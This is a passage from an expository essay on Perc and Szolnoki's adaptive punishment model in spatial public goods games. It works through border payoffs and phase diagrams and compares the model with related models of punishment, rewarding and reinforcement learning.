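Imitation can also lower or raise the fines by changing a cooperator's punishing activity, π. Along the border, a reacting cooperator earning −10.28 will almost certainly, if selected, copy a neighbour just out of range of the takeover, who did not react and earns 5.08. Its π then drops to zero earlier than it otherwise would. In the repaired gap, the returned cooperator earns less than the cooperator directly behind it, which has π = 1 but earns 6.59 because it has only one defector left to fine. The returned cooperator adopts that neighbour's π with probability 0.95. Imitation therefore spreads some punishing activity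 to the front line, where punishing reduces a player's payoff more.

This arithmetic shows that the fines reverse the payoffs inside a gap right after one or two takeovers. It cannot show which strategy wins, because hundreds of takeovers and repairs overlap along a real border. In the simulation with these values, cooperators eventually filled the whole lattice.

### Where the wording is loose

Perc and Szolnoki's description leaves open some details that anyone repeating the simulation would have to settle.

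The most important ambiguity is whether π falls when defectors fail to spread locally or across the whole lattice. The model's definition makes all cooperators lower their π "if defectors fail to spread", which could mean either. Perc and Szolnoki's results fit the local reading. They report that the interiors of large cooperative areas contain no punishers, because activity drifts to zero where no takeovers occur in the neighbourhood. Under the whole-lattice reading, π would almost never fall and fines would build up far behind the front, because even on a lattice of 200 by 200 players, some defector takes over a cooperator in practically every round as long as the two strategies share a long border.

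Later descriptions also suggest that punishment responds to local conditions. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013), players adapt their punishing to the failure of cooperation in their own groups. Perc and colleagues tie it to the success of neighbouring defectors. The clearest evidence comes from a companion model in which cooperators reward one another instead of fining defectors. Szolnoki and Perc (2012) used the same counter in that model, described in *Evolutionary advantages of adaptive rewarding*, and noted that defectors outside a rewarding cooperator's immediate neighbourhood spread undetected.

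Two local versions remain possible. Either every cooperator's π unconditionally falls by one at every second round, or it falls only if the cooperator has seen no takeover in the meantime. If a cooperator sees one takeover every two rounds, its π stays level under the unconditional version, but under the conditional one its π and its punishment costs grow without limit. The unconditional version is likelier because adaptive rewarding is defined that way, with all rewarding cooperators lowering their activity at every second round.

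The pace of the decline is also unclear. In the introduction, fines and costs fall "after a full round of the game", but in the model's definition π falls every second round. Under the introduction's version, a single unit of π would last at most one round instead of two, and fewer gaps would close in time. The definition of adaptive rewarding and the 2017 review both give every second round, so the simulations probably used that rate.

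Two smaller errors have less effect. The introduction describes cooperators as raising the fine "by a factor" Δ, but the formulas add Δ for each unit of π. The preprint of Perc and Szolnoki lets π fall whenever it is zero or more, so taken literally, π could reach −1. A cooperator with that value would raise both defectors' payoffs and its own. The journal version corrects the condition to π above zero.

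Perc and Szolnoki argue that punishers try to spend less both when punishment is no longer necessary and when it proves ineffective, but the rule accounts only for the first case. If fines fail to stop defectors, takeovers continue and π keeps rising, so a cooperator in a losing position spends more and more. It can escape this cost only by copying a cooperator with a lower π or by becoming a defector.

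### Phase diagrams for four cost ratios

Perc and Szolnoki's phase diagrams cover synergy factors (r) from 1 to 6 and label all cooperators C, whatever their π. The rule has a visible effect wherever cooperators survive below the benchmark of r = 3.74 or eliminate defectors below the benchmark of r = 5.49.

At α = 0.1, punishers pay a tenth of what they take away. Small values of Δ let cooperators hold part or all of the lattice at synergy factors where only defectors would otherwise survive. The whole diagram fits within Δ ≤ 4. All transitions are continuous, so the defectors' share shrinks smoothly to zero as Δ rises.

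At α = 0.5, cooperators can still win at every synergy factor r on the diagram if Δ is large enough. Below r = 2.7, the two strategies no longer coexist, and the outcome jumps from all defectors to all cooperators when Δ crosses a threshold that rises as r falls. At r = 1, the threshold is 6.5.

The result at r = 1 is strange because the group gains nothing from contributions. The fund returns exactly what the players put in, so a population of cooperators earns zero, the same as a population of defectors. Cooperators still win because the fines make defecting worse than contributing.

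At α = 1, punishers lose as much as they take away, and a minimum r for cooperators to survive appears for the first time. Below r = 2.48, cooperators die out at every Δ in the diagram, which ends at Δ = 20. This minimum is still well below 3.74.

When α = 2, punishers pay twice as much as they fine defectors. Cooperators survive only when r is at least 3.74, the same threshold as without punishment. But with a suitable Δ, adaptive punishment lets them eliminate defectors once r reaches 3.99 instead of 5.49.

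The payoffs on a straight border explain much of this pattern. If all cooperators near the border have the same π, a front-line cooperator's lead over the defector opposite is

11r/5 − 5 + (7/4)(1 − α)πΔ.

The first two terms come from the basic game and the last from punishment. When α is below 1, the last term is positive and grows with Δ, so a large enough fine step can make any straight border favour cooperators. At r = 1 and α = 0.5, this requires a πΔ of 3.2. The simulated threshold of 6.5 is about twice that, which seems reasonable because real borders are uneven and π usually varies between players.

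When α is exactly 1, the last term disappears, so fines and costs cancel along a straight border whatever Δ is, and the lead is positive only if r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27. The simulated limit of 2.48 is just above this value. The difference between 2.27 and the benchmark of 3.74 roughly measures how much uneven borders hurt cooperators when nobody punishes. Adaptive punishment at α = 1 removes most of this disadvantage, even though it gives cooperators no advantage along a straight border.

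When α is 2, punishing harms cooperators on a straight border. At r = 3.74, without punishment, their payoff is about 3.2 higher than that of the defectors opposite, and a πΔ of 2 is enough to erase that lead. Punishing also harms the cooperators beside a gap. In the example above, the new defector received 13 fines and each cooperator beside it paid for nine. Since each fine costs the punisher twice what it costs the defector, the cooperator loses more. This fits the finding that the rule does not change the survival threshold.

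Punishment works better against scattered defectors. For example, the simulation ends in full cooperation at r = 4.5, α = 2 and Δ = 1.8. With these values, a lone defector among cooperators earns 18 and its neighbours 15.7, so a neighbour that compares payoffs will probably copy it. Once one does, 11 cooperators respond with fines. The new defector's payoff falls from 16.2 to 8.1, while the three cooperators next to it still earn between 10.3 and 12.1 after paying for their fines. The new defector will almost certainly switch back if the simulation selects it, because many cooperators share the cost of fining only two defectors.

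The diagrams do not show what share of players are punishing at any moment, or how much they spend. At points in the C region, no punishers remain in the end.

### Smoother borders

*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) describes how borders between cooperators and defectors roughen by themselves when nobody punishes. A defector that breaks into the cooperators' line gains at first, but it is soon surrounded mostly by other defectors and has nobody left to exploit. It stops advancing, but the dent it leaves makes further invasions more likely. Cooperators and defectors coexist through a balance of these small advances and retreats.

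Adaptive punishment starts when a dent forms in the border between cooperators and defectors. Perc and Szolnoki call the cooperators who react "gatekeepers" and report that they straighten the border, after which defectors can no longer invade and π falls again. The straight-border estimate at α = 1 supports this explanation, because fines at that value don't help cooperators along a straight border and so can lower the survival threshold only by acting on uneven ones.

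Chen and colleagues also found that punishing at the border has limits. In one of their simulations, every cooperator always punished, and the punishers shared the full cost of the fines, however few they were. The interfaces between cooperators and defectors became somewhat smoother, and defectors deep inside the cooperators' areas struggled to spread. But at the front, where the punishers faced many defectors, punishing cost too much and the defectors won. Cooperators at the front also pay more under the adaptive rule. In the worked example, they paid three times as much as the cooperator behind the gap.

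Szolnoki and Perc let an area of adaptive punishers and an area of adaptive rewarders each compete against defectors under the same conditions (r = 2, Δ = 2 and α = 0.4). The rewarders advanced much faster. By step 300 some of them had reached the edge of the lattice, while the punishers had hardly moved. But the rewarders' border was irregular, because rewards help a lone cooperator push deep into defectors' territory, and defectors survived in it. The punishers kept their area compact as they advanced and eventually eliminated the defectors. Across the synergy factors tested at α = 0.4, punishers needed a clearly smaller Δ than rewarders to remove all defectors.

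### Why punishers exist only at the border

A takeover needs a cooperator and a defector side by side, and it raises π only within two steps of the lost cooperator. Cooperators deep inside a large cooperative area are too far from any takeover for their π to rise this way. Imitation can carry a positive π a little further inwards, but the countdown removes it there within a few rounds. Active punishers therefore form scattered patches along the border, where defectors have recently taken over cooperators. Stretches of border that defectors have not crossed for a while have no punishers, even though defectors are directly opposite.

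When the last defector disappears, takeovers stop and every π falls to zero, which takes two rounds for each unit of the highest π left on the lattice. The cooperators are then all alike, so punishers and non-punishers no longer compete. Under steady punishment, they could keep competing for millions of steps after the defectors had gone, and plain cooperators sometimes won.

Cooperators can still punish, however, because every cooperator has the rule and selection never acts on it. A new defector placed on the lattice would pay no fine until it took over its first neighbour. Up to 11 cooperators would then start fining both defectors.

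## In what sense the punishment arises spontaneously

Perc and Szolnoki present their model as an explanation of "the spontaneous emergence of punishment". That phrase could describe any of three findings:

- Acts of punishment appear in a population where nobody punishes at the start.
- A readiness to punish spreads through a population in which few players have it.
- Players with no such readiness acquire it because punishing raises their own payoffs.

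Acts of punishment do appear during the simulations, since every player starts with π = 0, whereas steady punishers are on the lattice from the first round. The game then determines where cooperators punish, when they stop and how much they spend.

The simulations can't show whether a readiness to punish would spread or be learned, because every cooperator has it from the beginning, and a defector who copies a cooperator gets it too. A cooperator that fines somebody for the first time is following a rule it already had, and it never competes with cooperators who lack that rule.

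The model contains nobody who is unwilling to punish, although Perc and Szolnoki's abstract credits adaptive punishment with deterring such players and describes the results as revealing ways in which punishment could have evolved. The model's second-order free-riders are only the cooperators whose π is currently zero, and some of them were fining defectors two rounds earlier. All of them will punish after the next takeover within two steps of them, whereas a plain cooperator under steady punishment never does.

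### A cooperator who never reacts

Testing whether readiness to punish can survive would require a third strategy, a cooperator whose π stays at zero whatever happens nearby. Cooperators would copy each other's type as well as π. Perc and Szolnoki did not simulate this. The payoffs around a single takeover give some idea of how such a player might fare at first, but this is only an inference, and it would take a simulation to show the eventual outcome.

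The table shows how a new defector compares with a cooperator beside it, depending on which cooperators react. The defector has just replaced one cooperator in the front row of the straight border from the worked example, with r = 2.8, Δ = 7.4 and α = 1.

| Who never reacts | New defector | Cooperator beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the 2012 model) | −16.77 | −12.69 |
| Only the cooperator beside the gap | −13.07 | 3.96 |
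| The whole front row | −5.67 | 3.96 |
| The two front rows | 5.43 | 3.96 |
| Everybody | 7.28 | 3.96 |

A single never-reacting cooperator saves 16.65 by not punishing, and its neighbours' fines still keep the new defector's payoff far below its own. The reacting cooperator on its other side earns −10.28 and will almost certainly copy it if the simulation selects the pair. Even a whole front row of never-reacting cooperators is safe, because the cooperators in the second row are close enough to fine the new defector heavily. Once the never-reacting layer is two rows deep, only one reacting cooperator remains in range. The defector then earns more than the cooperators beside it, and the gap is likely to widen.

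Another process works against the free-riders. When no fines are in force, a front-row cooperator on this border earns 5.08 and the cooperator behind it earns 8.44, so the front row keeps copying the second. If the second row consists of reacting cooperators, they soon replace an isolated free-rider in front of them. The free-rider has an advantage only near a recent takeover, and the fines from one takeover last at most two rounds.

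The fate of larger patches would probably depend on their type. At r = 2.8, defectors should invade an area of never-reacting cooperators, which need r = 3.74 without punishment, while reacting cooperators can resist invasion. This allows indirect territorial competition, which could favour the reacting type as it favoured steady punishers in some conditions. If takeovers are frequent, though, free-riders might spread through the reacting areas faster than defectors remove them, which could produce the rock-paper-scissors cycle that occurs under steady punishment. This would be less likely when fines cost little to impose, since at α = 0.1 the free-rider beside the gap would save only about 1.7.

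Punishment looks worse off in the reverse case, where readiness is rare. If only one of the cooperators beside the gap reacts, it earns −12.69 while the new defector still earns 3.58. At α = 0.1 the reacting cooperator would earn about 2.3, still less than the defector. Reacting cooperators would therefore need to occupy a patch of border together before their fines had much effect, and the rule does not bring them together.

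*Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies* (2015) comes fairly close to providing the missing test. Its lattice contains defectors and several classes of cooperators, from those that never punish to those that punish whenever defectors are in the group. The punishers in a group share the cost of the fines equally. Because each class is a separate strategy, the model can show how the willingness to punish evolves. However, a player's willingness is set by its class and does not rise after an invasion, so the model does not test the adaptive rule itself.

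### Punishing only when enough others will

A readiness to punish has trouble spreading when it is rare because a lone punisher pays to fine many defectors and changes little. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) lets punishers hold back until other punishers join them. Players interact in groups of 18 for an average of 25 rounds. Cooperating costs c and produces a benefit b that the whole group shares, so b/c corresponds to the synergy factor. Players inherit only whether they are punishers, and whether they cooperate depends on the threat of punishment.

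A group's interaction goes as follows:

1. Each punisher pays 1.5c to signal that it is willing to punish.
2. If at least τ other members have signalled, punishers cooperate. Otherwise they defect and don't punish. Nonpunishers defect in the first round.
3. If the punishers have reached their quorum, they jointly punish each defector, who loses 1.5c. With n punishers, each pays 1.5c/n², so four of them together pay a quarter of what one would pay alone.
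4. In later rounds, both types cooperate as long as the group punished the last defection. One time in ten, a player defects anyway.

When groups form at random, rare punishers still fail to spread. Those with τ = 0 punish alone, which benefits them only if cooperation yields enough for one player to recover the cost of punishing a whole group. Boyd and colleagues assumed that it does not. Punishers with a higher τ avoid that cost, but most find no other punisher in their group, so they bear the cost of signaling without any benefit.

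A punisher has an advantage over a nonpunisher only in a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where cooperation depends on each of them. With more punishers, any one of them would do better not to punish, because the group would cooperate anyway. Selection therefore favours punishers only when such groups are common enough, which requires the population to already contain a certain share of punishers.

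The outcome changes if groups contain some relatives. Boyd and colleagues set relatedness within groups at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foragers. Suppose 1% of the population are punishers and τ is 3. In a random group, a punisher finds the three others it needs about 0.06% of the time. If each groupmate independently has an additional 7% chance of sharing its type, it finds them about 15% of the time.

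With b = 4c and a threshold τ between 1 and 3, punishers in the model spread when rare, and the population settles at a stable mixture of punishers and nonpunishers. With b = 2c, punishers cannot invade at any threshold. At τ = 3, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher thresholds would allow, but punishers with higher thresholds cannot invade a population of punishers with lower ones.

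Boyd and colleagues also tested two kinds of free-rider. "Contingent cooperators" never punish, but they cooperate when enough players signal. They replace the nonpunishers and leave the share of punishers about the same, because groups at the threshold still need every punisher. "Liars" signal without punishing, and signaling has to lower a player's payoff enough to keep them out.

In the model, a readiness to punish spreads when rare, but this assumes some relatedness, a costly signal and a total cost of punishing that falls as more players join in. Without that last assumption, punishers would need to be much more common before they could persist.

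Perc and Szolnoki cite the model of Boyd and colleagues as a parallel to their own, since punishment in both is coordinated and infrequent. But the coordination arises differently. Boyd and colleagues' punishers give up some payoff to find out whether enough others are willing to punish. On Perc and Szolnoki's lattice, the eight to eleven cooperators near a takeover raise their π together because they all follow the same rule.

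### Punishment where players may stay out

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found another way for rare punishers to spread, without relatives or signals. They modelled a well-mixed population of 100. In each game, five randomly chosen players may join a public goods game with r = 3 or stay out and receive a safe income of 1. Those who join are cooperators, defectors or punishers. A punisher fines each defector 1 at a cost of 0.3. Players tend to imitate those with higher payoffs, and occasionally one switches to a random strategy.

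If everybody has to take part, defectors win. A lone punisher in a group with four defectors earns −1.6, while defectors in groups without punishers earn 0. In *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, a commentary on the study, Boyd and Mathew (2007) note that punishers would still eventually replace defectors by chance, but that this can take a very long time.

Punishment can arise indirectly when players can stay out of the game. In a population of defectors, a player who stays out earns 1 instead of 0, so nonparticipants take over. Few players then join the game, and the groups that form are small. A contribution returns 3/S to the player who makes it, where S is the number of participants. In a group of two it returns 1.5, so contributing raises the player's own payoff, and two contributors earn 2 each. A single contributor of either kind appearing among nonparticipants has about a one in four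 chance of taking over the population.

Without defectors, cooperators and punishers earn the same, so either may take over the population. If cooperators do, defectors soon replace them and the cycle starts again. Punishers resist defectors, and usually disappear only when cooperators replace them by chance. A single cooperator among 100 punishers has a 1% chance of doing this. Punishers therefore dominate the population for more of the time than any other type.

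For very rare random switching, Hauert and colleagues calculated how much of the time each strategy dominates:

| | Punishers | Cooperators | Nonparticipants | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation optional | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Participation compulsory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Optional, no punishers available | none | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Optional, punishers also fine nonparticipants | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% |

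These shares do not depend on the starting mixture, so punishers can establish themselves in a population that starts without any, as long as random switching sometimes produces one. When punishers also fine nonparticipants, their share falls to 40%, because a rare punisher then has to pay to fine nearly everybody. Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes little difference, since cooperators, defectors and punishers are rarely all present together.

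The result depends on a safe income that is better than playing in a game full of defectors and worse than playing in a game full of cooperators. Players must also be free to choose that income, and in Perc and Szolnoki's model they are not. Hauert and colleagues also point out that nobody can opt out of some real public goods, such as a stable climate.

*The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020) argues that models of this kind explain punishment only by relying on some other mechanism that already favours cooperation. In its model, a "public punishing game" follows a public goods game, and altruistic punishment evolves without such a mechanism. It evolves more easily when the system is close to a phase transition.

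### Levels of punishment that evolve from zero

In the models of Boyd and colleagues and of Hauert and colleagues, a player either has the punishing strategy or lacks it. In 2010, Helbing and colleagues proposed a model in which levels of punishment would evolve alongside strategies, so players could punish to different degrees. Players would explore different levels, keep successful ones for a long time and quickly drop unsuccessful ones. Helbing and colleagues expected punishment to spread more readily if players also migrated in search of higher payoffs.

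Perc and Szolnoki's model contains part of this idea, because cooperators copy each other's π. But π measures how much a cooperator is punishing at the moment. The 2010 proposal would have selection act on the tendency behind that punishment, which is the same for every cooperator in the 2012 model.

Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, let the tendency to punish evolve in a model without a lattice. Their agents play in groups of four. Each has a level of contribution and a propensity to punish, and both start at zero. An agent punishes each group member who contributes less than it does, spending the difference in contributions multiplied by its propensity to punish. The target loses three times that amount. Agents who run out of wealth die, and newcomers inherit a mixture of the survivors' traits, weighted towards the most successful,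 with small random changes.

Living agents also change both traits at random whenever something dissatisfies them, and Hetzer and Sornette compared different kinds of dissatisfaction. Purely self-regarding agents changed their traits when they earned less than in the previous period, and they remained much weaker punishers than people in laboratory experiments. Agents with "disadvantageous inequity aversion" changed their traits when they had contributed at least the group average but earned no more than the average. Their median propensity to punish settled at about a quarter, which closely matched the results of three experiments with students in Zurich and Boston. Several other forms of aversion led to far more punishment than in the experiments.

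This is stronger evidence for emergence than the 2012 model provides, since the population begins with no propensity to punish. But only the strength of punishment evolves. Agents can fine only those who contribute less than they do, in proportion to the difference, and cannot fine cooperators.

The competition also reduces the disadvantage of punishing. Agents have to keep up with their group's average earnings. An agent who spends 1 to punish takes 3 from one of its three groupmates, which lowers the groupmates' average by 1 too, so the agent's earnings don't fall relative to that average. It still falls behind a fellow contributor who doesn't punish. Because the propensity to punish cannot go below zero, random changes alone will tend to push it up from zero. A small positive value, like that of the self-regarding agents, is therefore weak evidence that selection favours punishing.

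The companion paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, derives similar results from agents who maximise the difference between their own payoffs and everyone else's. Disadvantageous inequity aversion spreads even when all agents start out purely self-regarding. In both papers, then, the willingness to punish comes with a concern for how one's earnings compare with others'.

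### Whether learners discover punishment for themselves

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test of whether players can learn to punish from payoffs alone. A reinforcement learner tries actions, estimates from its own rewards how much each is worth in a given situation, and increasingly chooses the best one, without copying other players. But a study can only test this if the learner is free to choose whether to punish, and many studies don't allow that choice. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a study of deep learning in spatial public goods games, notes that most existing frameworks combining punishment with deep reinforcement learning still rely on externally defined punishment rules.

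In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) place players on a lattice, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In this two-player game, defecting always earns a player more, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players use Q-learning, in which each keeps a table of the estimated values of cooperating and defecting for each number of cooperators nearby. The table has no entry for punishing, so the players do not learn whether to punish. In every round, each cooperator fines all neighbouring defectors with a fixed probability of 0.2, whether or not this has raised its payoff in the past.

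These players learn how to respond to punishment. Without it, about 47% of them cooperate. When the cost of punishing is low, larger fines steadily raise that share. When each act of punishment costs 0.4, fines up to about 0.62 lead nearly everybody to defect, while slightly larger ones lead to high cooperation. Cooperation collapses at the smaller fines because cooperators have to punish and can avoid the cost only by defecting. Since the model doesn't allow second-order free-riders, Zhao and colleagues' results don't show whether learners would take up punishment if they had a choice.

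Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, let agents learn whether to punish defectors, cooperators, both or neither. Five agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Each agent had a separate neural network that decided whether to punish based on what both players had just done. In some versions agents could punish their own partner, and in others a player from a different pair. Some versions also let them choose partners by reputation.

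Punishing cost an agent 10 and took 3 from the target. Dasgupta and Musolesi also gave agents a reward of either 7 or 12 for punishing a defector. The smaller reward left the punisher 3 worse off, a cost ratio of 1, and the larger left it 2 better off.

When punishing defectors lowered an agent's net payoff, no population learned to do it or settled on cooperation. Letting agents choose partners by reputation did not help, even though the simulation gave agents a better reputation for punishing defectors. When punishing defectors raised an agent's net payoff, every population learned to cooperate. The agents discovered punishment themselves, but only after the rules gave them a net gain for it. Those rules also removed the second-order free-rider problem, because agents who left the punishing to others missed out on that gain.

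Dasgupta and Musolesi based the profitable scheme on earlier work by Köster and colleagues, whose agents collect berries. They also describe a study of the division of labour among learning agents in which a rule obliges agents to punish. So none of the learners considered here took up punishment that left them worse off overall. Hetzer and Sornette's self-regarding agents likewise barely punished. In both cases, the punisher loses payoff at once, while the benefit comes later, when the defector changes behaviour, and goes partly to others.

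In the profitable version, agents who could punish only their own partners at first often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 episodes they began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable, and cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350. As defectors became scarcer, these agents had fewer chances to profit from fining them, and by episode 475 they punished less than those in any other version. Fines also fade under adaptive punishment when defectors stop advancing, but there they fade because the rule lowers π, not because punishing has become less profitable.

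## Adaptive against steady punishment in the same simulations

Under the adaptive rule, cooperators pay for fines only for a short time after a defector takes over a cooperator nearby. To test whether this works better than constant fining, Perc and Szolnoki ran both rules in the same simulation, with the same lattice, groups of five and imitation rule. A steady punisher's punishing activity, π, stays at 1, and any player who copies a steady punisher becomes one too.

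They published three such comparisons:

| | r = 2.8, α = 1, Δ = 7.4 | r = 1.7, α = 0.5, Δ = 5 | r = 4.5, α = 2, Δ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 62 by 62 | 240 by 240 | 240 by 240 |
| Starting pattern | A rough border between two areas | Layers of each strategy | Apparently random |
| Players in the steady run | Punishers, defectors | Punishers, plain cooperators, defectors | Punishers, plain cooperators, defectors |
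| Result with steady punishment | Only defectors | All three strategies, in a cycle | Plain cooperators and defectors |
| Result with adaptive punishment | Only cooperators | Only cooperators | Only cooperators |

The adaptive rule does better in all three, but the steady punishers fail for a different reason each time.

### Repairing a rough border

The comparison at r = 2.8 starts with an uneven border, which helps defectors. Steady punishers failed to close the breaks in their line, and the border grew rougher. Defectors pushed through it within about 20 Monte Carlo steps and eventually took the whole lattice. Second-order free-riding cannot explain this result, because Perc and Szolnoki left plain cooperators out of the steady run. Under the adaptive rule, cooperators near the breaks punished heavily for a short time, the border straightened, and the cooperators won.

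It is not obvious why constant fining should do worse here. Right after a defector takes over a single site on a straight border, the two rules give the same payoffs around that site, because every cooperator close enough to fine the new defector has just raised its π to 1.

The difference appears once a border has steps in it, where the line shifts by one site. At each step, a cooperator with two defecting neighbours stands next to a defector with two cooperating neighbours. The payoff formulas give the cooperator a lead over that defector of

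r − 5 + (5/2)(1 − α)πΔ

if all cooperators nearby have the same π. At α = 1 the fines and costs cancel, so at r = 2.8 the cooperator is 2.2 behind however large the steady fine is. Counting all their neighbours, it is about twice as likely as the defector to switch in any round. Each time it does, the step moves one site along the border and the defectors gain that site. A rough border has many steps, so steady punishers lose ground in many places at once.

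Adaptive cooperators also lose players at steps, but a player who switches back to cooperating starts with π = 0 while its neighbours are still fining. The table compares the two players at a step, and the adaptive case is taken just after a player switches back.

| Punishment in force | Cooperator at the step | Defector at the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Steady | −15.1 | −12.9 |
| Adaptive, just after the lost player has switched back | 3.4 | −3.7 |

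The returned cooperator is now 7.1 ahead. If the simulation selects the pair, the defector will almost certainly copy it, and the step then moves the other way. Under steady punishment, a converted defector has to pay to fine the defectors around it as soon as it converts, when most of its groups contain several of them.

Adaptive fines also rise above the steady level when a gap widens. This arithmetic covers only single steps and gaps and doesn't prove that the cooperators must win, but it suggests that part of the adaptive rule's strength comes from sparing new cooperators the cost of punishing.

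### Avoiding the cycle

At r = 1.7, defectors survive under steady punishment because of cyclic dominance, in which plain cooperators displace punishers and then lose ground to defectors. Perc and Szolnoki followed this cycle for 1,800 steps from a layered start. The run with adaptive punishment began with layers of cooperators and defectors, and the cooperators drove the defectors out.

Steady punishers are strong against defectors here, leading them by 3.1 on a straight border and by 2.95 at a step. They probably fail to win only because of the plain cooperators.

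The adaptive population also contains cooperators who are not punishing. Where every π along a stretch of border is zero, defectors earn 1.3 more than the cooperators opposite and soon take one over. In the steady run, defectors can continue through such a patch until they reach punishers. In the adaptive run, the cooperators in the patch begin to punish after the first loss. The new defector then earns −11.8, against −5.2 for the cooperators beside it and 0.6 for the one directly behind it. Non-punishing cooperators therefore never form a lasting area in which defectors can spread freely, so the cycle has no third strategy.

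### When punishing costs twice the fine

At a synergy factor of 4.5, cooperators and defectors coexist without punishment. In the steady run, the punishers died out quickly, leaving that mixture. At step 100 of the adaptive run, defectors seemed about to take over, but a large enough cluster of cooperators had survived, and it grew until the defectors were gone.

Steady punishers lose this contest through indirect territorial competition, the same process that lets them win when punishing reduces their payoff less. On a straight border, a plain cooperator earns 4.9 more than the defector opposite, while a punisher earns only 1.75 more. Beside a gap, the plain cooperator earns 2.3 less than the new defector, and the punisher earns 4.55 less. Plain cooperators therefore resist defectors better, and defectors take over the punishers' areas first.

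Steady punishers would be very useful once defectors are rare. A lone defector among plain cooperators earns more than its neighbours and can spread, but among steady punishers it would earn 9 while its neighbours earned 13.9, so it would soon switch strategy. However, steady punishers disappear while defectors are still common. Adaptive cooperators survive to the later stage because they lose no payoff to punishing where defectors are not advancing.

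The cooperators' near-defeat at step 100 suggests that the adaptive rule offers little protection early in a run, when defectors surround most cooperators. On a small lattice, the cluster that saved them might not have formed. Perc and Szolnoki reduced this risk in their phase diagrams by using larger lattices near transition points. The published comparison, however, is a single run.

### Free-riders in the companion model of rewards

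At r = 1.7 and r = 4.5, the steady and adaptive populations differ in more than the punishment rule. The steady population includes cooperators who never punish, while every cooperator in the adaptive population is ready to punish. The cooperators who never punish cause the steady punishers to fail in both runs, so much of the adaptive rule's success may come from their absence.

The closest available test is Szolnoki and Perc's model of adaptive rewarding, which includes second-order free-riders. The lattice starts with equal shares of defectors, plain cooperators and rewarding cooperators. The rewarders use the same counter as adaptive punishers. A rewarder gives πΔ/4 to each of the other cooperators in its groups, whether or not they reward anyone, and loses α times that amount from its own payoff. The plain cooperators are the second-order free-riders because they collect rewards and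 give none.

At r = 2 and α = 0.1, defectors survived steady rewarding at almost every value of Δ, except in a narrow intermediate band. Plain cooperators exploited the rewarders, defectors exploited the plain cooperators, and the three strategies displaced one another in a cycle. Steady rewarding removed defectors reliably only when α was below 0.05. With adaptive rewarding, plain cooperators never became established, and rewarders eliminated defectors at much lower values of Δ. An adjustable incentive can therefore break the cycle even when free-riders are present from the start, which makes the result at r = 1.7 more convincing.

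At r = 4.4 and Δ = 0.4, rewarders beat plain cooperators when α was 0.5 but lost to them when α was 0.9. With a larger Δ of 1.4 and α = 0.42, all three strategies survived without cycling, and plain cooperators and defectors formed a mixture that held out against the rewarders. At r = 3.5, plain cooperators could no longer survive among defectors alone, but small patches of them persisted where rewarders met defectors.

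Free-riders thus did best against adaptive rewarders when the incentive was expensive and the synergy factor was high enough for plain cooperators to survive on their own. The same two conditions hold in the punishment comparison at r = 4.5, where punishers pay twice what they take away. Fines and rewards work differently, so the parallel is loose, but cooperators who never punish could plausibly change the outcome there.

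### Why fines keep a better line than rewards

When Szolnoki and Perc compared adaptive rewarding with adaptive punishment, without plain cooperators, punishers eliminated defectors at a smaller Δ than rewarders did and kept a more compact border. The table shows how the two incentives shape a border at r = 2, Δ = 2 and α = 0.4. It gives the cooperator's payoff lead over the defector in three positions, assuming that every cooperator nearby has a π of 1 or the equivalent rewarding activity.

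| Position | No incentive | Rewards | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border, against the defector opposite | −0.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Beside a gap, against the new defector in it | −3.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| One site ahead of the border, against the defector in front | −1.4 | 0.7 | −2.5 |

Rewards give cooperators the larger lead on a straight border, which explains their fast advance. But the border becomes ragged from both sides. Rewards let a cooperator who has moved ahead of the others go further, and a defector who breaks into the line still earns more than the cooperators on either side because rewards don't lower its payoff.

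Fines have the opposite effect in both uneven positions. Cooperators all around the defector in the gap fine it, and it falls behind. The cooperator that has moved ahead has to fine so many defectors that it usually switches back. The border therefore stays compact, and spatial reciprocity, which depends on cooperators sharing mostly with one another, is fully effective.

A smaller Δ doesn't necessarily mean a lower total cost. On the straight border above, each rewarder in the front row pays 2.6 and each punisher 1.4. Each reward of 0.5 costs only 0.2 and makes somebody better off, whereas each fine leaves both sides with less. Szolnoki and Perc suggest that their result may help explain why societies maintain order mainly through sanctions. The minimum Δ gives that suggestion limited support because it doesn't show which population earned more along the way.

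### Equal steps are not equal fines

The same difficulty affects the comparison of adaptive with steady punishment. Perc and Szolnoki gave both rules the same Δ, but a steady punisher imposes a fine of Δ every round, while each takeover adds Δ to an adaptive cooperator's fine, which can be zero, Δ, 2Δ or more. Using the same Δ therefore equalises neither the peak fine nor the average fine, since an adaptive cooperator may fine more harshly than a steady punisher at the moment of an invasion and still fine less on average.

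Perc and Szolnoki also did not publish a phase diagram for steady punishment on the same axes. All three comparisons lie in regions where the adaptive rule ends in full cooperation, so they give no evidence about the borders of those regions or about whether steady punishers win anywhere that adaptive ones don't.

The earlier diagrams by Helbing and colleagues can't fill this gap directly, because they fix the synergy factor and vary the fine and the cost independently. Raising the fine at a fixed cost in those diagrams lowers the cost ratio α, which is the cost per unit of fine. Helbing and colleagues report that a large enough fine lets steady punishers prevail whatever the cost, but α falls as the fine rises to that level. In the 2012 diagrams α stays fixed, so a larger fine always brings a proportionally larger cost.

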